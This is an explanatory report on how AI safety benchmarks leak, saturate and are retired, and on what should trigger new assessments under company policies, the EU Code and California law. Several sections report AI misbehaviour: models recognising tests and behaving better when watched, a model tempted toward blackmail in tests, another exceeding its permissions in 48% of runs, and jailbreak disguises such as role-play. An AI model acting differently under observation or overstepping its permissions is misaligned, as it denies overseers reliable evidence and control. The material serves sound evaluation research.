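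Questions drawn from recent sources suit capability tests better than refusal tests. LiveBench, for example, publishes new ones every month, so a model whose training ended earlier can't have learned them. Requests for dangerous information aren't tied to a date, since a question about a pathogen may be the same one people asked ten years ago.

For refusal tests, generating questions on demand is more practical. The AIR-BENCH Live software uses a language model to write eight prompts per risk, each in the voice of a different invented person. A larger model criticises the prompts, the first model rewrites them, and a human reviewer can then select the best five. New editions are quick to produce, but the project publishes its prompts as well as its software, so each edition can also leak. The project has no fixed schedule for new editions.

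#### AILuminate as an example

AILuminate, the industry consortium MLCommons' safety benchmark for chatbots, combines a private set of prompts with rotation. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, version 1.1 has more than 24,000 prompts per language in 12 hazard categories, including 12,000 for practice and 12,000 private prompts for the official test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* adds that 1,200 prompts are openly licensed for demonstration, and that developers can use practice results internally but can't publish them under the MLCommons name.

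The practice prompts are a random sample of the full set, so they should be about as difficult as the private ones. This gives MLCommons a parallel test set at no extra cost. A developer that trained on the practice prompts would probably score noticeably higher on them than on the official test.

MLCommons (2026) plans to replace prompts based on measurements rather than on a fixed schedule. It will retire prompts when they stop distinguishing between models, when nearly every model passes them, or when their results start to duplicate those of other prompts. It keeps reserve prompts to take their place. After each change, the system recalculates how well the set covers the 12 hazards and the range of difficulty, and requests new prompts to fill any gaps. MLCommons was still building the system in 2026 and has not published the values that would trigger a replacement.

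This arrangement also depends on the companies being tested. Thousands of harmful prompts would normally trigger a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons makes agreements with providers to let the prompts through. A provider that knows which account the test uses could in principle treat that account differently.

A smaller programme with 400 hidden questions could replace the oldest 100 after every round. Two consecutive rounds would then share 300 questions, enough for a direct comparison, and no question would stay in use for more than four rounds. A model tested in round one and again in round five would face an entirely new set, so the programme would need a way to link the old and new scores. It could publish the retired questions for outsiders to check, except any that contain dangerous information.

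#### Retiring a test in public

Replacing a test doesn't stop other people from using the old one. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks have no equivalent of the version numbers and retirement notices used for software. One of the five safety benchmark developers they interviewed had released a benchmark on Hugging Face and didn't know whether anyone was using it.

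*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers plan for a test's retirement when they create it. If only some questions have leaked, the developers can remove those and give the remaining set a new version number. If the task no longer makes sense, they should withdraw the whole test. In either case, they would publish a notice that gives the reason, names an alternative and explains how to interpret earlier results. If the developers no longer maintain the test, a public body such as the EU's AI Office could issue the notice instead. For the 400 biology questions, such a notice would let the official keep the January figure of 70%, which predates the questions' publication, and warn readers that the December figure of 95% may overstate the model's ability.

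## Checking whether test scores still carry information

Test scores can show very little even when the assessor keeps the questions private and the answer key up to date. Suppose the 400 biology questions never leaked and the five best chatbots refuse between 98% and 99% of them. These scores barely show which chatbot is safest, and a safer chatbot next year could hardly score higher. The scores may also be high because the models have learned to spot old attack prompts or can detect that they are being tested.

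### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. A benchmark that meets only the first condition has stagnated, meaning a better model could still pull ahead. The definition leaves out human performance because models can overtake people and still differ from one another.

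To measure how tightly the scores are bunched, the team compares the best model with the fifth-best:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ SE

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) ÷ √*n*]

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores, *n* is the number of items, and SE is the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation and near 0 when the gap is much larger. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

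Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 90%. With 400 items, √*n* is 20, the standard error is 0.083, *R* is 0.60 and the index is about 0.70. With 10,000 items, √*n* is 100, the standard error falls to 0.037, *R* rises to 1.35 and the index is about 0.16. So with the same two scores, the shorter test is on the borderline of high saturation and the longer one is well below it.

The index divides by √*n*, whereas the usual formula for a standard error divides by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the number of items would otherwise dominate the results. This choice makes the index strict. By the usual formula, the 5-point gap on 400 items is 2.7 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The usual standard error is therefore better for checking whether two particular models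 differ, and the index is better for comparing benchmarks.

The labels also depend heavily on such choices. When the team divided by *n* instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band (out of five), although their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92).

The formula doesn't check the second condition, that scores are near a ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79% on it, so by the team's definition it has stagnated. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, has an index of 0.92, and its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, so it meets both conditions.

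### How common saturation is

Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. The high share among young benchmarks matters more for planning than the trend, because it means that choosing a recent test offers little protection against saturation.

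The team also fitted a statistical model that included each test's age, number of items, popularity, format and other properties. Age and number of items predicted saturation most consistently. The result for number of items follows partly from how the index is defined, as the 400-item and 10,000-item examples show. Longer tests do measure small differences more precisely, but the statistical model isn't independent evidence of that.

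Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping a test private doesn't prevent saturation. Only four of the benchmarks they studied were private, too few to support a conclusion either way. The claim is still plausible, because models can saturate a private test by actually improving. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

Most of the 60 benchmarks measure general abilities. One of the few that concern safety or truthfulness, TruthfulQA, had an index of 0.55, with 6.7 points between the first- and fifth-ranked models.

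The study's scores are also out of date, since its leading models include o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. FrontierMath was one of the 60 benchmarks, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on its Tier 4 problems. The same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of a benchmark that Akhtar and colleagues had cited as an example of one that resists saturation over time. One model's scores can't show that the top five models are indistinguishable, but the share of benchmarks that are saturated is probably higher now than the study found.

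Benchmarks may also be wearing out faster, but this is less certain. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a cycle that once took years now takes months. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats this as an open question whose answer would require dated score histories and a definition of usefulness fixed in advance. A programme therefore has no reliable estimate of how long a benchmark will stay useful, so it has to check its own tests in each round.

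### A solved problem, an easy test or too few items

When the leading models all score near the top of a refusal test, the problem may be solved, the questions may be too easy, or there may be too few of them to reveal a real difference. Each explanation calls for a different response. Two chatbots that refuse 98% and 99% of the 400 biology questions differ by only four answers, which could easily be chance. If the group adds several thousand similar questions and a gap appears, the old test was too short.

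Adding similar questions is an expensive way to learn about models that refuse nearly all of them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why with a simple theoretical model of how well one item separates the best systems:

separating power = *φ*(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function *φ* is highest when an item's difficulty matches the capability of the best models, and it falls as items get easier or harder. An item that every model passes, or that every model fails, doesn't distinguish between them. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and covers leaks and deliberate training for the test.

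Harder questions are therefore a better way to check whether a test is too easy. For capability tests, El Filali and Bedar pass on advice from Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, that the best models should initially score between 0.1% and 10%. A refusal test could begin with hazardous requests that current models still answer. But an assessor who picks requests that one chatbot answered makes the test unusually hard for that chatbot. Its score will also tend to improve on a second run, because it answered some of those requests by chance. Choosing requests that several models answered, and leaving those models out of the first ranking, reduces both problems.

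Saturation is evidence that a problem is solved, but only if the models also do well on harder questions, new attacks and other languages. Even then, the assessor should read the few responses that were not refusals. A 99% refusal rate on 400 questions leaves four of them, and one could contain something dangerous.

A perfect score can also come from filters outside the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live* because API filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. These scores reflect the filters and can't show which model would be safer without them. The filters may also block too much, which the study didn't measure. They stopped every request in the category for advice in heavily regulated industries, where eight of the 14 models scored 0.11 or less because they nearly always answered.

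#### When the test measures a dangerous capability

Once a model gets the maximum score on a dangerous-capability test, the score no longer rules out the danger, and the test cannot measure how much more capable later models are. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so a successor twice as capable would get the same score.

Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. A version trained to help with every request scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. In its system card, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic cautions that the test appears saturated and relies on simulation. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model could manipulate real people, but it also can't support a finding that the model has no dangerous capability.

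A capability score can rise because a model refuses more often. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some tests, to get a conservative upper bound on what the model could do. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 10, for a score of 70%. If its successor also gets 60 right but refuses 25, its score is 85%. This adjustment probably explains the few large increases in GPT-6 Astra's results, according to the commentary. Comparing the two models therefore requires the number of refusals as well as the total score.

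### Attack prompts that models have learned to refuse

Refusal tests often disguise a harmful request to see whether a model still recognises it. These disguises become less effective as developers train models against them, even if nobody leaks the test's own prompts.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* shows how this happens. The team hid harmful requests in role-play, in long lists of harmless requests, or among added strings of text. It then trained the model on the cases where it had refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. An assessor who later uses the same disguises will measure how well the model learned to handle them, but may learn little about its resistance to new ones, as happened with Mitra's replayed attacks on Gemma 3.

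A model may also refuse because a prompt looks like an attack, whatever the request inside it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) expects this to become more common as developers build jailbreak resistance into training, and its team may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future. Assessors can already do so by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreaks. Suppose a chatbot refuses 60% of hazardous requests in plain wording, 98% of them inside a well-known jailbreak, and 90% of harmless requests inside that jailbreak. The chatbot is mostly reacting to the jailbreak, so a new one may get hazardous requests past it far more than 2% of the time.

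The MLCommons benchmark calls the safety a system loses under attack its "resilience gap", and reports some gaps that are near zero or negative. A negative gap means the system scored better when attacked, as one would expect if it refuses anything that resembles a jailbreak. Grading errors are another possible cause, and MLCommons plans to investigate with a better evaluator.

Refusing familiar attacks is still useful, because many people who misuse a chatbot copy a prompt they found online. An assessor should therefore keep testing the old attacks but report those results separately from the results of a search for new ones.

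### Models that recognise the test

Behaviour evaluations are also less reliable when a model behaves better because it thinks it is being tested. For this reason, in October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests, which tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model often said that it was being tested, according to the system card (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because the tests were all variations on three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised many of them without saying so.

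A model's written output is therefore a poor measure of what it recognises. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model did better than Opus 4.5 on a measure of stated awareness of being tested. Further analysis suggested that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when its output didn't mention the difference.

Different measures of a model's awareness that it is being tested can also disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that, on one measure, Opus 4.8 had higher stated awareness than Opus 4.7 and Mythos, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic trusted the first measure. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything it doesn't write down.

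According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Its internal activity also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on its behaviour.

Even a modest effect can distort a comparison between successive models if the newer one recognises tests more often. The measured rate of misconduct is a mixture:

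measured rate = *a* × rate when aware + (1 − *a*) × rate when unaware

Here *a* is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. In the following invented example, the models never misbehave when they recognise the test.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it recognises the test | 20% | 80% |
| Misconduct when unaware | 10% | 20% |
| Measured misconduct | 8% | 4% |

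The newer model misbehaves twice as often as the older one when it doesn't suspect a test, yet its measured rate is half as high. Anthropic found modest effects, which suggests that real distortions are smaller than this. But nobody can correct for them exactly, because *a* includes awareness that models don't express.

This makes some large improvements hard to interpret. One of OpenAI's new tests gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model may be better behaved, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now states that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness. OpenAI added this when it expanded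 the card's account of the limitations on 9 September, six days after publication.

An assessor can estimate how much test awareness affects scores without relying on what the model writes, for example by running the older and newer models on two versions of each scenario. One version has obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names and a conveniently placed secret, and the other is built from records of real use. If the newer model behaves much better in the obvious version than in the realistic one, and the older model doesn't, part of the apparent progress comes from awareness. This gives a minimum estimate, because a model may recognise the realistic version as a test too. Publishing each model's rate of stated awareness beside its score also helps readers see when two models' rates differ greatly.

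### Deciding in advance when to retire a test

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to retire a benchmark. Four can show up in the scores: saturation, contamination, unbalanced answers and, once somebody looks for them, a high rate of labelling errors. They cite a review that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. The other three reasons are that the task no longer matters, an assumption behind the test has failed, or the meaning of its labels has changed.

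They deliberately set no numerical thresholds, so each programme has to choose its own. It should do so before seeing the results, because people have reasons to keep or drop a test depending on its scores. Developers gain little by giving up a test their models do well on, and the test's creators may want to protect their earlier work. An assessor who expected a bad result might be tempted to drop a test that produced a good one.

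For a test like the one with 400 biology questions, the rules might look like this:

| Problem | Sign, fixed in advance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Top five models above 95% and within the margin of error in two rounds | Write harder questions |
| Outdated attacks | A new search succeeds at least three times as often as the old attacks | Report old attacks separately |
| Errors | Reviewers find faults in more than 5% of a random sample | Correct the set and give it a new version number |
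| Evaluation awareness | Stated awareness differs by more than 20 points between models | Publish no ranking until new scenarios are ready |

Putting the numbers in writing matters more than their exact values, which a programme can adjust after a trial round. The test's creators should make an exception for saturation if harder tests suggest that the problem really is solved. They can then announce the result and spend the effort on another risk.

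A saturated test can still show whether a change has broken something that used to work, a use that El Filali and Bedar distinguish from ranking models. If every model scores 99% on a test, it is useless for ranking, but a fall to 90% would stand out. The group could run 100 of the old questions in each round as such a check and spend the rest of its time on the new ones.

### Linking old and new scores

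Developers regularly change their tests between models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes new, harder safeguard tests, and OpenAI is replacing two of the older tests it used to check whether models reach its highest risk level. If a developer runs the new test only on the new model, a lower score could mean that the model is less safe or that the test is harder.

To separate these, the assessor needs to run both tests on the same models during an overlap period. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that a new benchmark can be run directly on models already tested with the old one, since they need no retraining. The assessor should use fixed snapshots, the same settings and the same judge for both tests, and should finish before the provider shuts down any of the older models. The group should include both weak and strong models, because if they all score 99%, their results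 can't show how the two tests relate.

The questions shared by the old and new versions of a test provide a second connection between them. Suppose the testing group replaces 100 of its 400 questions and gives the new test to an older and a newer chatbot. The table shows how many questions each chatbot refuses.

| | 300 shared | 100 retired | 100 new | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
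| Older chatbot | 210 | 70 | 50 | 280 (70%) | 260 (65%) |
| Newer chatbot | 240 | Not run | 60 | Not run | 300 (75%) |

On the shared questions, refusals rose from 70% for the older chatbot to 80% for the newer one, an improvement of 10 points. Their published scores, 70% and 75%, differ by only 5 points because they come from different tests, and in the overlap run the older chatbot scored 5 points lower on the new test. Adding those 5 points to the newer chatbot's 75% gives about 80% on the old scale, which agrees with the shared questions.

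Adding five points doesn't work for scores near the top, because 98% would become an impossible 103%. The assessor can instead shift the log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the refusal rate. The older chatbot's log-odds are 0.85 on the old test and 0.62 on the new one, so the assessor adds 0.23 to the log-odds of each score on the new test. This converts 75% on the new test to 79% on the old scale, and 98% to 98.4%.

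A link also adds uncertainty. If the retired and new questions are treated as random samples, the 5-point correction has a standard error of about 1.7 points. By round five, the group will have replaced all 400 original questions and will need four links to compare scores with round one. If the links' errors are independent, the combined correction has a standard error of 1.7 × √4, or about 3.4 points, and a 95% margin of nearly 7 points either way. Keeping a small hidden set of questions through all five rounds would also allow a direct comparison, as long as those questions don't leak or become saturated.

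The method also assumes that the new questions are harder by the same amount for every model. *AIR-BENCH Live* shows that this assumption can fail badly when all the prompts are rewritten. Scores fell by an average of 0.06 across the 14 models, but the changes had a standard deviation of about 0.07. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 on the new prompts. Adding back the average drop gives an estimated old score of 0.55, but its actual old score was 0.69. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same correction gives 0.70, but the actual old score was 0.61.

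An assessor should therefore use several models to link the old and new tests, and include the spread of their results in the margin of error. When the spread is as wide as in *AIR-BENCH Live*, or when the new test measures a different risk, it is better to end the old series and start a new one. The first report in the new series can then list both sets of scores, unconverted, for the models tested on both.

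## Deciding what should trigger a new assessment

A programme can't run a full assessment every time a provider changes something, so it needs a rule for when to run one. Most existing rules rely on a calendar date, growth in training computation, a release, or a measured change in a model's results.

| Basis of the rule | Changes it covers | Changes it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
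| Calendar date | Gradual ones, such as better prompts and new jailbreaks | Sudden ones, until the next date | Launch just after the cut-off date |
| Training computation | Large training runs, often before release | New tools, system prompts and classifiers | Stop each run just short of the limit |
| Release or deployment | New models, before the public can use them | Silent updates and, usually, use inside the company | Describe a new model as a minor update |
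| Measured change | Announced and silent ones, if they affect the test results | Anything the tests don't cover | Train the model on the reference tests |

A programme usually needs more than one type of trigger. If a snapshot stays in service for a year without a new release or training run, users may still learn to get much more out of it, and only a scheduled date or a repeated measurement would prompt a retest. But if the provider loosens a classifier the day after a scheduled assessment, the change could go unexamined for months if a date is the only trigger.

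### Dates and training computation

Anthropic's first policy on severe risks, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations. Anthropic once finished three days late because its teams were still improving their methods for eliciting the models' abilities, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Even so, some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it had probably not seriously underestimated its models, but in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

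The new rule combined time with computation. Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. That meant either at least four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Effective compute takes account of better algorithms as well as larger training runs:

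growth in effective compute = growth in computation × growth in algorithmic efficiency

A model trained with twice the computation and twice the efficiency has four times the effective compute, so it would reach the fourfold limit. It also matters whether developers compare a new model with the last fully assessed model or only with its predecessor. Suppose a developer follows an assessed model with a series of models, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, none reaches the limit. Compared with the assessed model, the third has 3.4 times the effective compute and the fourth has 5.1 times, so the fourth needs a new assessment.

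Anthropic counted the other improvements in calendar months because it had no precise way to measure them. A rule based on computation alone would miss them, and this gap has probably grown now that post-training matters more. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a developer had followed such a rule, because they rarely know how much computation it used or how efficient its algorithms were.

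Other companies have set intervals too. Naver, a South Korean company whose policy appears in METR's December 2025 collection of safety policies, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, promises to send its AI governance board and executive committee detailed internal reports on its capability evaluations at least every six months. Microsoft retests at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools.

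Such commitments are unusual. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' published policies against 65 criteria, including how completely they specify the frequency of evaluations. On that criterion, Anthropic scored 100% because its rule covered both time and computation, Naver scored 90%, and seven companies scored 10% or less.

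These grades measure written commitments, and a company may test more or less often than its policy requires. They are also based on Anthropic's older policy, because the current one no longer contains the fourfold rule.

Stelling and colleagues also found that ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring risk factors outside their own models, such as more capable attackers or easier elicitation. A company that doesn't watch for such changes needs a fixed date for its next assessment, because the changes can occur without a new release or training run to trigger one.

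### Anthropic's current timetable

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model, as well as any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from high-stakes misalignment or from automated research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

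Anthropic introduced the coverage date so that it could write thorough reports without having to add very recent changes at short notice. However, this can lengthen the wait before a Risk Report covers a new model. If Anthropic releases a model the day after a coverage date, the model could be in use for about seven months first, because the report in preparation may appear about 30 days later without it and the next may take another six months.

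Anthropic must publish sooner in two cases. When it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. When it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It also continues to release system cards with new models.

Both duties depend on Anthropic's own judgement of what counts as "significantly", which the policy does not define with a number. For internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, which may be long after staff begin using the model. A developer could therefore delay the deadline by delaying the decision. An outside reviewer could check for such delays more easily if the policy also set a limit counted from the first day of internal use.

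### Releases and updates

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon base their rules mainly on deployments. The versions that METR collected in December 2025 differ in which changes to an existing model count:

| Company | New models | Changes to existing models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, and agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff use them | Significant new features or access to fine-tuning, if these make the existing report inapplicable; updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability |
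| Google DeepMind | The first external deployment of each frontier model | Versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
| Amazon | Every frontier model, during training and before deployment | Major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities |

These rules are partly circular, because a developer often can't tell whether an update has brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability until it has tested the update. Google DeepMind deals with this by running automated benchmarks, for example after a training run, to decide whether a fuller risk assessment is necessary. Amazon's wording is more cautious in one respect, because it covers updates that *could* enhance capabilities and doesn't require proof of an increase before retesting.

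None of the three clearly requires a new assessment when a company loosens a classifier. Loosening a classifier doesn't make the model more capable, so it falls outside the rules on capability gains, but it can expose users to a capability the model already had. OpenAI could treat it as a significant change in deployment conditions, but the examples it gives are fine-tuning access, released weights and new features.

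DeepMind's duty to reassess later versions ends when it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. If people still use the older model, attackers can still find new ways to misuse it. A programme should therefore keep testing a model until people stop using it, even if the company has deployed a more capable one.

### What counts as a substantial change in law

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples of changes that could do this include further post-training, access to additional tools and more computation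 at the time of use. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it should update the report before the change reaches the market.

For a developer's most capable models, the Code also requires at least one updated report every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. The exception for unchanged models does not account for improvements in how people use them, although the general duty to update still applies if a new technique undermines the original justification.

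In a passage that METR quotes, the Code also requires signatories to act if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. They could therefore have to act on a forecast from the lead-time formula before any test result crosses a threshold.

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough. Developers can therefore adapt the rule to their products, but they could also define the phrase narrowly.

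The California law also covers internal use. Large developers must describe how they review their risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

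The EU has a more precise definition for companies that modify somebody else's model. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that such a company takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Abraham and Bucknall object that this threshold mainly covers fine-tuning. A new system prompt or a weaker classifier may use almost no training computation, so it would not reach the threshold even if it greatly changed the answers users get.

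### Whether a release should be the deadline

A release seems like a natural deadline for a new assessment because developers already test their models and publish system cards then. But it is also when the company is under the most pressure to finish. If a risk report is the last thing holding up a launch, managers may push staff to complete it on time even if the work is poor.

An assessment triggered by public release may come too late. By then, employees may have been using the model for months, possibly to build its successor, and someone could have stolen the weights. A duty tied to release also doesn't apply to a model that the company keeps for itself. It may encourage the mistaken belief that a model poses no risk until customers can use it, or even give a company a reason to keep a powerful model private.

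One alternative is to require a report every quarter, or within about a month of each release, with an extra reporting requirement for internal models that are far more capable than the public ones. This would give staff time to do the work properly, but people could use a new model before anyone had reported on it. Until then, the developer would be relying on the old model's results as evidence about the new one. That is reasonable only if capability grows gradually and the existing safeguards are strong enough for any model the developer might train in the next several months. If progress speeds up, reports have to be more frequent.

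The case for blocking a release until the model passes certain tests is strongest when nobody could undo the harm. A developer can withdraw a chatbot, but it can't recall downloaded weights or information that has already helped an attacker. Blocking the release also gives the developer a commercial reason to fix whatever is wrong.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic held back the launch of a new model in November 2026 because its classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough. The company gave itself six weeks to improve its safeguards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it could extend the delay in January. It also limited the model's use by staff, which shows that a developer can restrict internal use as well as public release. The decision was voluntary, however, and doesn't show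 that a company under more commercial pressure would do the same.

Anthropic's rushed elicitation in 2024 happened under a three-month calendar rule, which also weakens the argument that release deadlines are especially bad for quality. Any fixed deadline can lead to rushed work, and a company can at least postpone a launch if the tests are not finished.

A gate could also come earlier, at the end of training. Johnson reports that Anthropic will try waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train future models. РБК's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026) reports that Amodei has called for a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after the training of a new frontier model. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks just to measure a time horizon, so two weeks is enough for a few important tests but leaves little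 time to act on the results.

Event triggers and calendar schedules work best for different tasks. Before wide internal use and again before public release, the company should run a short set of decisive tests, such as checks of whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards hold. The long report, with its full reasoning and outside review, can follow on a calendar schedule. If the company would have to rush the short tests, it should delay the launch.

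### Triggers based on measurements

A few companies have written numerical thresholds into their policies. Magic, a company that builds coding models, has committed to adding a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations if a model scores above 50% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. If those evaluations aren't ready by then, Magic must halt further development. The rule is easy for outsiders to understand, and anyone with access to the model can check the score. But once a model passes 50%, the threshold can't be used to decide when the next assessment is due.

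xAI requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before deployment, on an internal test that it developed with SecureBio. On SecureBio's separate BioTIER test, xAI's Grok 4.7 failed to refuse about 1 in 5 hazardous prompts in early November 2026. The two tests use different questions, so this doesn't show that xAI broke its rule. It does show that a pass can depend heavily on which questions the developer uses.

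Abraham and Bucknall propose a more general system in which regulators would replace vague terms such as "material change" with three types of trigger, each leading to a different duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A score on a set of benchmarks moves past a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of prompts, or a new dangerous capability appears | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
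| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated limit, for example in meaning or in how reliably they follow a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, classifier, search source, router, tool, tokenizer or limit on computation per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The main advantage of this approach is that it covers the whole deployed system, so a provider would have to disclose a changed classifier even if the weights stayed the same. It also keeps costs down, since a change of style would lead to a documentation update, not a full assessment.

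Abraham and Bucknall raise several objections to their own proposal. They leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much, and somebody has to decide both. Providers may also learn to do well on the reference tests while their models change in other ways. Rotating the tests, or giving trusted outsiders private ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The system also suits hosted services better than models with downloadable weights, because other companies can modify those models without involving the original developer.

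They also expect providers to resist fixed thresholds, which would raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and limit their freedom to make unannounced changes. They respond that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they don't claim that AI carries the same risks.

Another weakness is that the component trigger requires only disclosure. If a provider loosened a classifier, it would log the change, but a full re-evaluation would follow only if somebody reran the refusal prompts and found a significant difference. The system would work better if every logged change to a safeguard, tool or system prompt required a short rerun of the relevant tests.

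### Five changes and what to test

Suppose a developer has just completed a full assessment of a chatbot. The chatbot refused 95% of hazardous questions and gave in to a mistaken user in 10% of cases. Without safeguards, the model completed 20% of a set of dangerous agent tasks, below the developer's danger threshold of 50%.

The developer decides in advance which changes would call for further assessment. It compares every later version with the fully assessed one, looking for a five-point fall in refusals, a ten-point rise in completed agent tasks, or a ten-point rise in giving in to mistaken users. All the figures in this example are invented, and real limits would have to allow for chance variation.

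| Change | Test before launch | Example result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Everything, with new attacks | Any | The full round is due whatever the first results show |
| Fine-tuned update | Refusals, agent tasks and a new search for jailbreaks | Refusals 94%, agent tasks 35% | Run a full round, because capability has risen by 15 points |
| New system prompt | Refusals and behaviour tests | Refusals 95%, gives in to mistaken users 25% of the time | Fix the prompt or repeat the full behaviour evaluation; keep the capability results |
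| New tool | Agent tasks with the tool, and attacks hidden in what the tool returns | Agent tasks 52% | Hold the launch and run a full round, because the system has passed the danger threshold |
| Loosened classifier | Hazardous and harmless questions, and a new search for jailbreaks | Refusals 88% | Hold the launch and reassess the safeguards; keep the capability results |

The new tool leads to one of the most serious decisions, although the developer hasn't changed the weights. Many company rules would cover the tool only if the company considered it a significant feature or a major update. The fine-tuned update's refusal rate has hardly changed, so a developer that reran only the refusal test would have missed the rise in capability.

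The right response for the classifier also depends on what the model can do. In the example, the model completes only 20% of the dangerous tasks, so the developer might accept a slightly lower refusal rate to block fewer harmless questions. If the model were above the danger threshold, the classifier might be the main protection, and even a two-point fall in the refusal rate would be a reason to delay.

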